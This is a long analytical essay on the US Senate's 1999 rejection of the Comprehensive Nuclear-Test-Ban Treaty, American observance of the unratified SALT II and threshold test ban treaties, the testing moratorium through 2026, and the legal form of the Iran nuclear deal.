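The two parties disagreed about whether the Senate had spent enough time on the treaty. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, cited the number of days of hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee, and Helms the hours of debate on the floor. Both figures are in the Congressional Record (1999) for the day of the vote.

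| Treaty | Days of Foreign Relations hearings (Daschle) | Hours of floor debate (Helms) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1991 | 5 | 6 |
| START I, 1992 | 19 | 9½ |
| START II, 1996 | 8 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 14 | 18 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 1 | 22 scheduled |

Daschle said only 14 hours of debate were scheduled on the test ban, while Lott expected 15 or 16. By either estimate, senators debated it on the floor for longer than most arms control treaties. But they skipped the committee stage and the bargaining over conditions that had helped the chemical weapons convention pass. The Armed Services Committee did hold three days of hearings in early October, when most of the votes against the test ban were already firm.

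The White House began a public campaign on 4 October, and the next evening senators from both parties told Clinton over dinner that he would lose. From then on, his staff argued for the treaty in public while trying to postpone the vote. In *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote*, Dannheisser (1999) reported for the government's news service that by 8 October supporters and opponents agreed the treaty would fail, and that Clinton had joined the call for delay.

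Lott would agree to a delay only if Clinton requested it in writing and promised not to bring the treaty back while he was president. Clinton made the request on 11 October, in a letter that the U.S. State Department's *Clinton Asks Senate to Postpone the Vote on CTBT October 12* (1999) reproduces in full. He wrote that holding the vote then would harm national security and relations with allies. He would not make the promise because, in Berger's view, it would have signaled to the world that the United States was giving up on non-proliferation for an election year.

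On 12 October, 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats tried to offer an assurance of their own. In *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay* (Warner, Lugar and colleagues, 1999), they asked the leaders to postpone the vote until the next Congress, which would meet in January 2001. They acknowledged that they disagreed about the treaty. Republicans John Warner and Richard Lugar would have voted against it that day, and Democrats Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Biden would have voted for it. The senators added that they could not foresee a crisis serious enough to make the Senate return to the treaty sooner.

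Daschle offered Lott a similar pledge, with an exception for "extraordinary circumstances". He was thinking mainly of new nuclear tests in South Asia, where the Pakistani army seized power that day. Lott tentatively agreed. But changing the date required unanimous consent, and Helms, Kyl and three others told Lott they would object. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, said on the floor that a delay would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty.

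The Senate could still have avoided voting on the treaty on 13 October. It had moved to other business, and Lott needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. His motion would have failed if five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter the day before asking for a delay had joined the 45 Democrats. It passed 55–45 because every Republican voted for it, including all 24 signers and the four who supported the treaty. Warner explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their own leader. Daschle told the Senate that this was the vote that killed the treaty.

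Another reason Helms preferred rejection to delay was that the United States, as a signatory, had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it was pending. He argued that this duty would leave the ban "effectively in force", and he wanted the next president to be free to set a new testing policy. Daschle replied that only the president could end the duty.

In the final vote, Republicans John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter joined 44 Democrats in favour. Robert Byrd, a Democrat who had complained that afternoon about how little time Lott allowed for debate, answered "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). With 99 senators voting yes or no, the treaty needed 66 votes and fell 18 short. Some counts put the shortfall at 19 because they use 67, two-thirds of all 100 senators, as the threshold. At the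 end of that Congress, the treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee.

### The arguments over the treaty itself

The opponents' most effective argument was about ageing warheads. Owens (1999), who had handled congressional relations for the government's nuclear weapons programmes in the 1980s, put the average age of American warheads at 14 years in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*. Most were designed to last 20. Materials inside a warhead decay in ways that are hard to predict, and designers would need about a decade to find out whether computer simulation could replace tests. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 report from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems.

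Kimball answered with a 1996 study by all three laboratories, which found that nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of some 830 defects discovered between 1958 and 1993. Engineers found nearly all the others by taking sample warheads apart. The two sets of figures measure different things, because an engineer may want a test to check a repair even when no test was needed to find the fault. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Foreign Relations Committee that factories could avoid the need for such tests by continuing to remake old parts to the original specifications, which earlier tests had already proved.

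Senators on both sides relied on the three laboratory directors. In February 1998 the directors had told Clinton that they were confident in stockpile stewardship, and the U.S. State Department reprinted their statement among its endorsements of the treaty. They were more guarded before the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore gave the programme an "excellent chance" of success, but said that it was "not a sure thing" and that every year it had received less money than requested (Tarter 1999, *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*). John Browne of Los Alamos was confident in a fully supported programme, but said that budget shortfalls and a growing workload were lowering his confidence each year (Browne 1999, *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*).

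Opponents used this testimony in the floor debate the next day, and the directors issued a clarification that same day. In *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors*, Robinson, Browne and Tarter (1999) wrote that nobody could guarantee the weapons indefinitely without tests, but that they were confident in a "fully supported and sustained" programme. If the programme failed, Safeguard F would let the president withdraw from the treaty and test.

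The testimony and the statement are compatible. The directors thought they could probably maintain the arsenal without testing if Congress and later presidents kept funding the work, a condition missing from the sentence supporters had been quoting since 1998. Robinson told the senators that it was "incomplete and misleading" to describe his support without the safeguards. He called the country's record of keeping such promises "dismal". After the 1963 treaty took effect, the budget for staying ready to test had fallen by about half each year. He worried most about the period two to four administrations ahead. Robinson, a senior American weapons official, thus doubted whether later presidents would honour a promise Clinton had made at home, much as a foreign government might doubt a promise made to it.

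Opponents also doubted that the treaty's inspectors could detect careful cheating. The monitoring network might miss explosions below about a kiloton, and a tester can muffle larger ones. The CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting very small tests at its Arctic site. Robinson considered a strict zero-yield rule unverifiable. He said the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed the rule while others tested up to the limit of detection.

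Secretary of Defense William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that some small tests would go undetected but thought they would not matter militarily. Kimball explained that an explosion of less than a few hundred tons reveals too little about how a two-stage hydrogen bomb would perform. Robinson thought small tests could still help with certain designs, so the disagreement was partly about which weapons a cheating country would want.

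The two sides also disagreed about whether a test ban would stop new countries from getting the bomb. Robinson pointed out that South Africa had built weapons without testing any. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, wrote to Helms on the day of the vote that local rivalries drive decisions to seek nuclear weapons and that restraint by the major powers had never much affected them. Supporters had a better case on advanced weapons. Robinson himself doubted that a country could develop a powerful and varied arsenal without tests, and thought that an international norm against testing might slow such an effort.

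Six former secretaries of defence opposed the treaty. John Foster, a former weapons designer, also opposed it, arguing only on technical grounds in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr. Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (1999). Shelton and four earlier chairmen of the Joint Chiefs supported it, as did 32 American winners of the Nobel prize in physics.

Much of the dispute was about whether the ban should be permanent. The United States had not tested since 1992, and most Republican opponents wanted to continue that moratorium, according to the U.S. State Department's *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), so the country was already accepting the risk to its warheads. The day after the vote, Clinton argued in *The President's News Conference* (1999) that the treaty would have made other countries do what the United States had already done. For opponents, the difference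 was that a president can end a moratorium at any time. Supporters answered that Safeguard F also gave the president a way out of the treaty, but Kissinger thought the right to withdraw "more theoretical than practical", because a president would be very reluctant to leave an agreement with so many members. Owens pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which still restricted American missile defences after 27 years.

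These opponents assumed that the United States would keep the treaty, and they worried that it would do so for too long while others cheated. They may have underestimated how easily a president can leave a treaty. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Owens had used as his example.

### What the two-thirds rule explains

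The two-thirds rule helps explain why the Senate voted on the test ban at all, although the treaty would have lost under majority rule too. Once Kyl had 34 firm opponents, Lott could safely schedule a vote. If approval had required only a simple majority, even Kyl's count of 42 opponents would have left the result open. The 45 Democrats and four Republican supporters would have been one vote short of a tie, which Vice President Al Gore could have broken. Lott would probably have left the treaty with Helms, and it would have gone unratified without a public defeat, like the Law of the Sea Convention.

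The final count is a poor measure of what senators thought of the treaty, because once everyone knew it would lose, an undecided Republican had little to gain by breaking with the party. John McCain said that he had to vote no "at this time" and would have preferred to wait. Chuck Hagel, who also voted no, wrote with the Democrat Joseph Lieberman three days after the vote that a clear majority of the Senate still hoped to find common ground on a test ban. After months of hearings and some negotiated conditions, the treaty might well have won a majority, though it is much less certain that it could have reached the 67 votes it needed.

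Party discipline best explains the timing of the vote, since 62 senators wanted to wait and a simple majority could have postponed it. Lott's own position also mattered, because conservatives had attacked him for voting for the chemical weapons convention in 1997 and he had told Democrats that he would not go through that again. The need for unanimous consent also gave five senators a veto over any negotiated delay, which they could have used even if treaties needed only a simple majority.

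White House neglect helps explain why only four Republicans voted for the treaty. Clinton's aides told Deibel they had deliberately held back because a public campaign would have turned the treaty into a party fight. That would justify lobbying quietly, but Kimball found that supporters made little progress in 1998 and 1999 with the Republicans they needed, and Clinton had no senior Republican promoting the treaty within the party.

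The treaty's content still mattered. Lugar had supported arms control agreements for years, but he voted no because he thought this one fell short of earlier treaties. Hagel, Warner and Pete Domenici had also declared against it by the end of the first day of debate. They disliked the rushed process but also objected to the treaty itself.

Lott told reporters that senators had rejected the treaty because it was flawed and nobody could verify it. Clinton called the vote "partisan politics of the worst kind". Both men described the same Republican effort to line up votes. Clinton complained that many Republicans had committed themselves before the Senate agreed to a vote, while Lott said his side had the votes because "we had been doing our work". Kyl's count supports both statements. Lott's explanation does not account for the 24 Republicans who asked for a delay and then voted to go ahead,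 and Clinton's leaves out Lugar's vote and his own administration's two years of relative quiet on the treaty.

Kimball put more of the blame on supporters. He thought a small group of determined opponents succeeded because the president had not led, the treaty's backers had miscalculated, and most senators knew little about the subject. He admitted that nobody can know whether a better campaign would have won.

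Deibel agreed that politics and substance had worked together, but he also blamed the treaty's design. He argued that by asking for a total and permanent ban, the administration required senators to be nearly certain about the future of warheads, monitoring and war. He thought Clinton should have seen how hostile leading Republicans were and sought a shorter or less complete ban. American negotiators had started with a ten-year escape clause and an allowance for very small tests, but dropped both because other governments objected. A weaker ban would have been easier to pass in the Senate, but it would have been harder to negotiate with other governments and would have prevented fewer tests.

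Deibel's explanation is probably the most useful of these to a foreign government. Diplomats in 1996 could see that the treaty was permanent and absolute, and that the Senate's Republican majority included many sceptics. They could not have known about the vote count that Kyl would begin three years later.

### How other governments reacted

On 8 October, three allied leaders, Tony Blair of Britain, Jacques Chirac of France and Gerhard Schröder of Germany, published an appeal in the *New York Times* urging the Senate to approve the treaty. The Acronym Institute reproduced the appeal, which the Arms Control Association called unprecedented. It did not change the result, because the most important undecided Republicans had come out against the treaty by the end of that day.

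Afterwards the three governments were among the most upset, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Condemns U.S. Rejection of Key Arms Control Treaty*. George Robertson, the secretary general of NATO, hoped that the vote was "not a permanent position". Russia's foreign ministry called it a serious blow to the whole system of nuclear agreements, though USIA (1999), the American government's overseas information agency, noted that Russia had not ratified the treaty either. Some observers abroad also blamed the White House. The Washington correspondent of a Düsseldorf newspaper wrote that for more than three years it had ignored the chance to seek a consensus.

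Other governments mostly criticised the vote and kept to their own plans. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Aftermath Of US Senate CTBT Rejection* (1999) reported in November that Russia and China said they still intended to ratify. The treaty's provisional secretariat continued building the monitoring network and hoped the United States would join before the network was finished.

The most serious complaint concerned a bargain made in 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, decided to make it permanent. The United States badly wanted this, and to get it the nuclear powers agreed to complete a test ban by the end of 1996. Thomas Graham, a former American arms control ambassador, reminded reporters of the bargain the morning after the vote, in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*. He predicted that countries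 which had only reluctantly accepted the permanent treaty would see the failure to ratify as "an act of bad faith".

Those countries had reason to feel cheated. They had made a permanent concession, and in return they got a finished treaty that the United States had signed but was not bound to carry out in full. It is harder to show that Clinton himself acted in bad faith. His government completed the negotiations on time, was the first to sign and asked the Senate for its consent, though it did not work very hard to get it. Graham described the 1995 promise as one to complete the treaty, which did not guarantee that the Senate would approve it.

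Graham also feared that China and Russia would resume testing and that the non-proliferation treaty might slowly unravel. John Steinbruner, a Brookings scholar at the same press conference, predicted the first few years more accurately. He expected little visible effect at first, because most governments would choose to believe that the United States would reverse the decision. By 2002 no new nuclear power had emerged, and the United States was still observing its moratorium on testing.

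In a statement on the night of the vote, which USIA (1999) sent abroad, Clinton called the defeat a "detour" and said that "the United States will ratify the test ban treaty". The Senate has not voted on the treaty since.

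## What the United States did under treaties it signed but never ratified

After the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, Clinton promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons while he was president (Dannheisser, 1999, *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*). The United States had also signed two arms control treaties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and observed their limits for years without the Senate's consent. In all three cases other countries got real restraint from an American signature, but that restraint depended on each president continuing to think it served the United States.

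### The 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It bans underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for sixteen years, but in 1976 each separately announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a technical account of American testing, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention as the basis for observing the limit before ratification. It adds that the two countries allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, because designers cannot predict the force of an explosion exactly.

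The limit did little to restrict American testing. It did not apply until the end of March 1976, so the laboratories had time to finish their largest tests, and they could keep testing smaller devices afterwards.

It was harder to tell whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. Seismologists estimate the force of a distant explosion from the shock waves it sends through the ground, and the same explosion produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others. American officials who calibrated their estimates to the Nevada desert could therefore overestimate the force of Soviet tests. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty was stuck in the Senate under President Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

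In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with making ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty possible. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September without a dissenting vote. It entered into force on 11 December. Informal observance had kept both sides near the treaty's yield limit, but neither had a right to measure the other's tests on site until they ratified it.

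### SALT II, 1979 to 1986

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty limited each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower ceilings for the most dangerous types. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted. Carter said the United States would keep to the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did.

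Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" in his campaign against Carter, but in 1982 he announced that he would do nothing to undercut existing arms agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This made military sense because the Soviet Union might have expanded faster than the United States if both had dropped the limits. It was still producing large missiles that could have carried more than the ten warheads SALT II allowed.

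In 1985, Reagan retired an older submarine with 16 missile tubes, the *Sam Rayburn*, to keep the United States under one of the treaty's ceilings. A new submarine, the *Alaska*, was about to begin sea trials, and its 24 tubes would have put the country over the limit.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that he would base decisions about American forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT ceilings. He mainly cited Soviet violations. SALT II let each side introduce one new type of light land-based missile, and the Soviet Union had deployed a second, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of an old one. American officials also accused it of encoding the radio signals from its missile tests so heavily that the United States could not check its compliance. The Soviet government denied breaking the treaty. The United States was developing a second new missile too, nicknamed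 Midgetman, which the same rule would have forbidden.

In the same announcement, Reagan retired two more old submarines, citing their cost and military value. That kept the United States within the ceilings for another six months, until November 1986, when the Air Force put into service its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles. The House of Representatives had voted that summer to deny money for exceeding the limits, but the provision did not become law.

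SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so Reagan observed it for longer than its terms required. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when Brezhnev signed. A ratified treaty would have required it to destroy roughly 250 of them, but it never made those cuts. Informal observance kept both arsenals near their existing size but did not get either side to carry out the treaty's reductions.

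### A moratorium that depends on the president

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and Congress passed a temporary moratorium that autumn. Under the statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the United States could not test underground after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India did so in May 1998, so when the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, American law no longer prevented a test. The moratorium then depended on presidential policy and whatever duty the United States had taken on by signing the treaty.

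Later presidents kept the moratorium on explosive nuclear testing, whatever they thought of the treaty. George W. Bush's administration opposed ratification but conducted no tests. Trump's first administration also conducted none, although it abandoned decades of official support for ratification and its officials debated a test in 2020 as a way to put pressure on Russia and China in arms talks, according to Rusten (2026) in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*.

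Most military advice favoured restraint. In the early 1990s the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan for 15 more tests over four years to make three types of warhead safer in accidents. The Arms Control Association reported that the Defense Department rejected the upgrades as a poor investment. Rusten notes that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the country does not need to resume explosive tests. By August 2025 the laboratories had run 34 subcritical experiments, in which the chain reaction dies out.

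The United States has also paid a large share of the costs of the treaty's monitoring network, though not reliably. The network belongs to the CTBTO, the provisional organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty to take effect. The United States was responsible for nearly a quarter of the organisation's budget, but in 2007 the organisation suspended the country's vote over a $38 million debt, The Washington Times (2007) reported. The United States later pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild an underwater listening station in the southern Indian Ocean, according to the CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*.

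In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, Thomas DiNanno, now the State Department's under secretary for arms control, put the usual American payment at $29 million a year. He wrote that Congress would pay for the monitoring system but not for the organisation's overheads. DiNanno was a harsh critic of the CTBTO, but he allowed that the monitoring system might have some value to the American military. That value helps explain why the payments continued under presidents who disliked the treaty.

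At the end of 2025 the United States had paid only part of its 2025 dues to the CTBTO, according to the organization's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). As of 23 August 2026, the CTBTO did not list it among the countries that had paid all or part of their 2026 dues, while China and Russia had each paid part. The United States may simply have been late.

### Trump's instruction to test

On 29 October 2025 President Trump posted that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". President Vladimir Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Trump did not explain whether he meant tests of that kind or explosive ones. Within days his energy secretary said that the work would consist of system tests and "non-critical" experiments.

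The administration then moved further from the treaty. In 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the test ban. It was the only country to vote against the resolution, while 168 voted in favour. The United States explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for others to ratify.

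On 6 February 2026, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden them by decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves. China called the charge "outright lies" and a pretext for American testing.

Eleven days later an assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 that day, and that there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied that its network had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far weaker than an explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest the network can currently identify, and Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause. The Center for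 Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site, according to AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026). Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that by October nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations, which also covered Russia.

Yeaw also gave the clearest official account of Trump's instruction. He said the United States would return to testing, but at the level it believed China and Russia had reached, not with the huge blasts of the 1950s. He gave no date and left the decision to Trump. Yeaw said the country would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage", the phrase the laboratory director Paul Robinson had used against the treaty in 1999.

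In September, Kimball said the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring how to do it. On 30 September, the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the technique American officials accuse China of using.

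The lack of a nuclear explosion in the first year after Trump's post is weak evidence that he has dropped the idea. The Congressional Research Service gives the official preparation time as 24 to 36 months from a president's decision. If Trump's post was that decision, a test would be due between late 2027 and late 2028. The president could shorten the wait by declaring a national emergency and waiving safety and environmental rules.

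### Russia and China as signatories

Russia ratified the test ban in 2000, after the Senate had rejected it, but in November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification. Russian officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remains a signatory and still voted for the UN resolution in 2025. It has promised to keep its moratorium as long as the United States does. After Trump's post, Putin ordered officials to develop options for testing, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States tested first.

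The parity argument was convenient for Russia, which was at war in Ukraine and had tolerated the imbalance for 23 years. But Putin would not have had this excuse if the United States had ratified the treaty. The Russian authorities also blame the United States for the treaty still not being in force, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary.

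China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it, though it supports the treaty at the UN. China's leaders do not face an independent legislature that could block ratification, so they are choosing to delay, and they can defend that choice by pointing to the United States. Rusten recommends that the United States and China ratify together and that Russia ratify again.

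The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force: those of the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

### What the signature did not provide

On-site inspections are meant to settle disputes like the one over the Chinese test site. Inspectors could look for radioactive traces and signs of a cavity. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and the United States has helped keep it from entering into force. As a result, neither country can use inspections to support or refute the American accusation.

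Governments have looked for substitutes. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another use radiation detectors at their subcritical experiments to check for a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Trump administration has held quiet talks with China about its arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October 2026 CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). Such visits could reduce suspicion, but either government could end them at any time.

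American officials disagree on whether the signature still binds the country. DiNanno argued that any obligation ended when the Bush administration publicly disowned it, and that President Biden could not restore it without ratification. But in a joint statement of September 2016, the United States and the four other permanent members of the Security Council said that a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Security Council took note of the statement in a resolution, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) recounts.

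The case for a continuing duty looks stronger because the 2016 statement is more recent than anything Bush's officials said, and "not currently pursuing" ratification falls short of a clear refusal ever to join. However, Article 18 does not specify whether one government can revive a duty that an earlier one has ended. Trump could also end any remaining duty with an announcement.

This uncertainty weakens American complaints about other countries. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that China had hidden its tests because it knew they violated "test ban commitments". China, like the United States, has signed the treaty but not ratified it. A government that denies having any duty under a treaty is poorly placed to enforce that duty against another country, though DiNanno could reply that China never disowned its signature. In 2000 the Arms Control Association warned that the Senate's vote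 would deprive the United States of the moral and legal authority to press other countries not to test.

### Why the limits held

| Treaty | What the United States observed | What it gave up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | No tests above 150 kilotons, 1976–1990 | Larger tests | Ratified in 1990 |
| SALT II | Ceilings on missiles and bombers, 1979–1986 | Some ageing submarines | Exceeded in November 1986 |
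| Comprehensive test ban | No nuclear explosions, under a moratorium begun in 1992 | Tests its officials considered unnecessary | No test by October 2026, but Trump has said testing will resume |

Reciprocity played a part in all three cases. Carter and Reagan both made their observance of SALT II conditional on Soviet behaviour, and Yeaw justified a return to testing by citing what he believed China and Russia were doing. The Article 18 duty seems to have had less influence. Diplomats could cite it, and it may have made an open breach more embarrassing, but Reagan exceeded the SALT II ceilings for reasons of policy and Soviet conduct, without first having to win a legal argument.

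Self-interest explains more. By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped, and it has better computer simulations than its rivals. If everyone resumed testing, China would probably learn more than the United States would. A moratorium that preserves an American lead is easy for a president to keep. Keeping it for 34 years does not show how a president would behave if the laboratories reported that an important warhead no longer worked. Robinson worried about that situation in 1999, and it has not yet arisen.

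SALT II comes closest to testing whether the United States would observe an unratified treaty when that required military sacrifices. Reagan gave up a submarine to stay within the treaty's limits in 1985, but in 1986 he refused to hold back new bombers to do so. The evidence is mixed because he also believed that the Soviet Union was cheating, and the treaty's original term had run out. Either reason might have led him to stop observing the limits even if they had required no sacrifice.

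The United States kept its testing moratorium when India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and when North Korea tested as late as 2017. But none of those countries had an arsenal close to the American one. Chinese tests would put more pressure on the moratorium, because China's arsenal is growing quickly and new test data could help it design better warheads.

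## How agreements made by one president are reversed by another

The SALT II limits and the testing moratorium lasted as long as they did because several presidents found them useful. Barack Obama made two larger commitments without a Senate vote, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and Donald Trump withdrew from both. Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, and Trump withdrew from it again in his second term.

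### Why presidents avoid the Senate

Presidents mostly avoid the Senate because they expect to lose there. In July 2015, a House committee member asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty. Kerry, who had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when it gave up on the Law of the Sea Convention, answered that passing a treaty had become "physically impossible". Republicans held 54 Senate seats that year. Even if every Democrat had supported an Iran treaty, Obama would have needed 21 Republican votes, and only 13 Republicans had voted for New START.

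A president may also not legally need a vote. Congress has passed many statutes that let the executive branch waive sanctions, adjust trade rules or limit pollution, and a president can promise another government to use those powers in a particular way. Such a promise takes effect quickly, and the president can drop it quickly if the other side cheats.

A president who skips Congress can promise only what existing laws and budgets allow. Such a president also wins no votes from the other party, which then has no stake in the agreement and can campaign against it. When that party wins the presidency, its president inherits the same laws and can use them to do the opposite.

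### The Iran deal on paper

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent for fifteen years. That level is enough for power reactors but far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer.

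Nobody signed the Iran nuclear deal. When Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked why, the State Department replied that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and consisted of political commitments. As Weybrecht (2015) explained in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, the sanctions statutes already let a president waive many of their penalties, so Obama was in effect telling Iran how he would use that discretion. Congress did not have to change the law, and a later president would have the same discretion to bring the sanctions back. Some waivers also expire unless the president renews them, and the one that covers foreign banks handling Iran's oil money lasts 120 days at a time.

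Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, who had defended congressional-executive agreements in the 1990s, argued in *The Atlantic* that the next president could not simply repudiate the deal. They compared it to agreements Congress had authorised, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement. The State Department's letter badly weakened that argument, as their opponent in the debate pointed out in *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (Opinio Juris, 2015).

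The United Nations Security Council also endorsed the deal, in Resolution 2231. Parts of that resolution are legally binding, but John Bellinger, who had been the State Department's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, argued that it did not require the United States to lift its own sanctions, a reading Iran has always disputed.

The State Department told Pompeo that the success of the Iran nuclear deal would depend on verification and on the American ability to reimpose sanctions, whether or not the text was binding. That was a reasonable answer to the risk that Iran would cheat. But if the United States stopped meeting its own commitments, Iran's main recourse was to expand its nuclear programme again.

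### The senators' letter

On 9 March 2015, four months before the Iran nuclear deal, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Senator Tom Cotton's office published the full text in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*. The senators wrote that they would regard any deal Congress had not approved as an executive agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would still be in office, "perhaps decades" later.

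Opinio Juris' *47 US Senators Send Iran's Leader an Unnecessary(?) Primer* (2015) judged the senators' letter "very accurate" on American law, if a little strange, except for the common mistake of writing that the Senate ratifies treaties. The article also pointed out, awkwardly for the senators, that if a later president would have to revoke the deal, Obama presumably had the power to make it.

The Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* reports that Obama accused the signatories of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a president who revoked an agreement that way would violate international law. His argument would have been good if the two sides had gone on to sign a binding agreement, but the form they chose gave it little legal support.

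USIP's *GOP Letter and Responses* names the seven Republicans who did not sign the letter. One was Bob Corker, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who was trying to win Democratic votes for a bill that would let Congress review the deal.

### A vote that opponents could not win

Corker's bill, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, became law in May 2015. Only one senator, Cotton, voted against it. It covers any agreement with Iran about its nuclear programme, binding or not. The president must send the text to Congress within five days and may not relax statutory sanctions while Congress reviews it. The review normally lasts 30 days, but the act allowed 60 for a deal that arrived during the summer, as the 2015 deal did.

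Under the review law, Congress could stop the sanctions relief by passing a resolution of disapproval, but the president could veto it, and opponents would then have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. This meant that 34 senators could save an agreement by sustaining a veto, whereas the same number can block a treaty under Article II.

Obama did not need the veto. On 10 September 2015, all the Republican senators and four Democrats voted to end debate on disapproval, but their 58 votes were two short of the 60 required. The other 42 senators voted against. The next day the House rejected a bill approving the deal, 162–269. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) records both votes.

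The deal therefore went ahead although majorities in both houses had voted against it. Ethics & International Affairs' *American Reliability* (2018) described the review law as a compromise that many members were glad to accept, because they could vote no without being responsible for killing the deal. The votes were a more useful warning to Iran than the letter because they showed that a Republican successor to Obama would meet little resistance in Congress if he left the deal.

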